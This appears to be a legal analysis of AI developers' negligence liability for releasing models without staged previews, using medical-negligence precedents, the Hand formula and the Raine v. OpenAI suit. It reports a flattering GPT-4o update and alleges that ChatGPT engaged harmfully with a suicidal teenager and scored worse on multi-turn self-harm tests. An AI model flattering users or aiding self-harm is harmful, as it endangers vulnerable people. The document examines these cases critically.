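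A company usually owes this duty to people who use its product in foreseeable ways. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty when a user deliberately hurts someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

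In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues expect that patients could sue a developer for negligence if it failed to test a surgical AI system rigorously on suitable data. A claimant who relies on IDEAL must also show that reasonable care included a staged release.

### The claimant's argument and the replies to it

Suppose a developer releases a new version of the note-taker to every hospital on the same day. The version leaves allergies out of 3 per cent of its drafts. A doctor signs one of them, a colleague prescribes penicillin, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer argues:

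1. Careful innovators expose a few people to a new risk before they expose many.
2. The developer could have released this version in stages.
3. A staged release would have revealed the missing allergies in time.
4. It was therefore unreasonable to release the version to every hospital at once.

In reply to the first point, the developer can say that many surgeons do not stage new operations, including some who claim to follow IDEAL. The lawyer therefore has to argue that surgeons should do so, and that the reasons also apply to software.

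The second point is easy to prove for a hosted model, because developers have repeatedly given a small group access to new models first. A developer may object that it would have lost customers by waiting, but that shows only that staging was expensive. Even a developer that published its model's weights could have offered a hosted version first.

Whether staging would have revealed the fault depends on the kind of fault. If one hospital had compared 100 drafts with recordings of the consultations, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing allergy. The argument is much weaker for a fault that takes a year to cause harm, or one that only attackers exploit. The family must also show that the developer would have acted on what it found. OpenAI, for example, tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first and still launched it.

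Even if the first three points are right, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The developer might have found the missing allergies by running the new version on 1,000 stored consultations, without exposing any patient. Delay can also do harm, such as when the new version corrects a worse fault in the old one. A court would have to weigh the preview against these alternatives.

### How courts judge a doctor who tries something new

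The starting point in England is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant and without holding him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

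In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to be rare. The case also shows how hard causation can be to prove. A hospital doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but only a tube in his airway would have saved him, and she said she would not have inserted one. His family had to show that she would have inserted it, or that any competent doctor would have. They lost because a respected expert thought it reasonable not to insert one. The family in the note-taker case could lose in the same way if the developer persuaded the court that, even after reading the preview results, it would reasonably have gone ahead.

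When an operation is new, there is no accepted practice to follow, so courts look at how the doctor went about it. In *Hepworth v Kerr* (1995), an English judge found an anaesthetist negligent for lowering a patient's blood pressure far below the usual limits to give the surgeon a clearer view. The patient suffered spinal damage. The anaesthetist had used the technique on about 1,500 patients without testing it properly. The case helps the claimant because the judge criticised wide use without evidence. But the judge also thought the pressure was unnecessarily low, so the case doesn't establish that every innovator must proceed in stages.

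American courts traditionally compare a doctor's conduct with accepted practice in the specialty, and many protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of colleagues. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done and treat accepted practice as strong evidence. Surgeons who depart from accepted practice lose some of this protection, and it matters more whether they told the patient the operation was new. Courts occasionally overrule the whole profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient a simple glaucoma test during her twenties and early thirties, although their colleagues did not routinely test patients under 40. Few other courts have followed the decision.

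### Deference without a profession

Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors share a long training, publish their results, answer to licensing bodies and owe duties to individual patients. AI developers have no equivalent, and legal scholars such as Choi and Sharma are still debating whether they should have professional duties. If a court asked for a responsible body of opinion on releasing frontier models, many of the best-informed witnesses would work for a few companies that profit from releasing them quickly. English courts have extended *Bolam* to other skilled occupations, so a developer could ask for the same treatment, but it would then need to show that the industry's practice has a logical basis beyond commercial convenience.

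Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not be held to the same standard as California's psychotherapists, who may have to act when a patient makes a credible threat against somebody. OpenAI may well be right, since a chatbot's developer does not know its users as a therapist knows patients. But it would be awkward for a company that disclaims a profession's duties to ask courts to defer to its judgment as they would to a profession's.

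Outside the professions, an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution.

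The T.J. Hooper, a case about tugs without working radios, weakens both sides' appeals to custom. A developer can still be liable when its rivals also skip previews, and the fact that surgeons stage their operations is not enough to prove a claim. The claimant has to show that a preview was worth the burden. This was easier to show for radios because they were cheap and other tugs that heard the forecasts took shelter.

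### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed this kind of weighing as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless not to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Courts seldom calculate the figures, but the formula shows what the two sides are arguing about.

Suppose a preview costs $20 million and has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion in harm. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has such a fault, the preview's expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $25 million. That is more than the preview costs, so leaving it out looks careless. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected saving is only $15 million, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The expected saving equals the cost at 4 per cent.

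The length of the preview also affects whether the claim succeeds. Suppose a two-week preview costs $10 million a week, and the first week has a 40 per cent chance of catching the fault while the second adds 10 percentage points. At a 3 per cent chance of a fault, the first week prevents an expected $12 million in harm and the second only $3 million. On these figures, a claimant would lose by demanding two weeks but win by demanding one.

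The probability is the most disputed figure. The developer's accounts can show roughly what a preview costs, and after an accident the court has evidence of the loss. But nobody has a long enough record of similar models to calculate how often one has a billion-dollar fault. Reliably telling a 3 per cent rate from a 5 per cent rate would take about 700 comparable releases, which would take more than a century at one every ten weeks.

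Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a fault that has killed somebody no longer seems unlikely. Courts are supposed to judge the risk as it appeared beforehand. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. They lost because doctors did not know of the danger in 1947, when the operations took place. A developer could use the same defence for an ability that nobody could reasonably have discovered before release, but would have much more trouble if its own testers had warned that something was wrong.

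The example also shows that a claimant can prove breach and still lose on causation. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so the claimant would narrowly fail if the preview had exactly a 50 per cent chance of catching the fault. Some American states compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery, but English courts have refused to do so in ordinary medical negligence cases. The claimant would need evidence about the particular fault, such as how often it occurred and how easily a user could have noticed it.

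### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out their allegations about the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The parents have yet to prove these allegations at trial.

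The parents allege that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They say Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming. They also quote an unnamed employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

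The parents also criticise what OpenAI tested. They infer from a later document that it had evaluated GPT-4o mainly with single questions, on which the model scored 100 per cent in a category covering self-harm instructions. When OpenAI used conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. If each test conversation had an independent 26.5 per cent chance of failure, ten conversations would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. OpenAI published the lower score more than a year after the launch, so the score may not apply to the version it first released. But if the allegation is right, OpenAI could have found the weakness with a better test, without exposing any customers to it.

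A short preview might have missed the harm. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 and died the following April, and his parents describe a dependence that grew over months, which a two-week preview could not have revealed. They also allege that just before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse discussions of self-harm, and that it loosened ChatGPT's instructions again in February 2025. Staging helps to reveal faults a developer doesn't know about, so it is less relevant to changes the developer chose to make. The February change could still support a different argument, that OpenAI should have repeated its safety tests after changing the instructions.

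Altman's defence of OpenAI's methods may help the parents more. They quote him as saying in April 2025 that the company learns by deploying its systems and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". That is a good reason to release a model to a few people first, but not to release it to hundreds of millions.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) quotes a filing in which OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg's Metz reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If a court accepts OpenAI's account, the parents could lose on causation or receive less in damages, however rushed the testing was.

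In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated *Raine* and eleven other cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

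No reported ruling in 2026 seems to have decided whether releasing a model without a preview was negligent. The rulings so far have concerned earlier stages of the litigation. One example involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a suit over his suicide while a state court heard a separate case about her death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. Proof of causation in one claim may therefore not settle another, even when both concern the same model and the same user.

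### Using a developer's release policy against it

The Raines also rely on OpenAI's own rules. They allege that its Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and that employees were dismayed that the company treated it as an afterthought. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what it knew and which precautions it thought feasible. But breaking such a rule does not prove negligence, because a company may demand more of itself than the law does. Virginia's courts have traditionally refused to accept private rules as proof of the legal standard.

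The broken rule must also have some connection with the harm. Even if OpenAI had skipped one of its framework's tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, that test would probably not have shown how GPT-4o handled a long conversation with a suicidal teenager. A release policy is much stronger evidence when it covers the danger in question. If the note-taker's developer had promised hospitals a two-week pilot to check for missing allergies and then cancelled it to meet a sales target, the family could point to that broken promise and would hardly need the comparison with surgery.

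A law that makes the policy binding would strengthen the claim further. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat breaking a safety law as carelessness if the law exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight cases described in the request to coordinate the OpenAI suits used this doctrine, all relying on California's ban on assisting suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A claimant might use the doctrine with SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, but it would fit badly in a case like *Raine* because the Act is aimed at catastrophes.

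Developers could respond by writing vaguer policies that promise only to act responsibly, because a promise to hold back any model that fails a stated test gives claimants something to quote. American law already deals with part of this problem. If a developer introduces staged releases after an accident, the claimant generally cannot use the change to prove that the developer was negligent. But California courts allow such evidence in strict liability claims, and claimants can use the new policy against the developer in cases about later accidents. Legal protection for incident reports would not solve the rest of the problem, because a release policy is a promise about future conduct rather than an account of what went wrong.

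A clear policy can also help the developer. If it ran a preview, set the pass mark in advance and recorded why the model passed, it could show a court that it took the risk seriously, even if the preview missed the fault. Without those records, it would have to reconstruct its reasons after someone was hurt, when a jury might be less likely to believe them.
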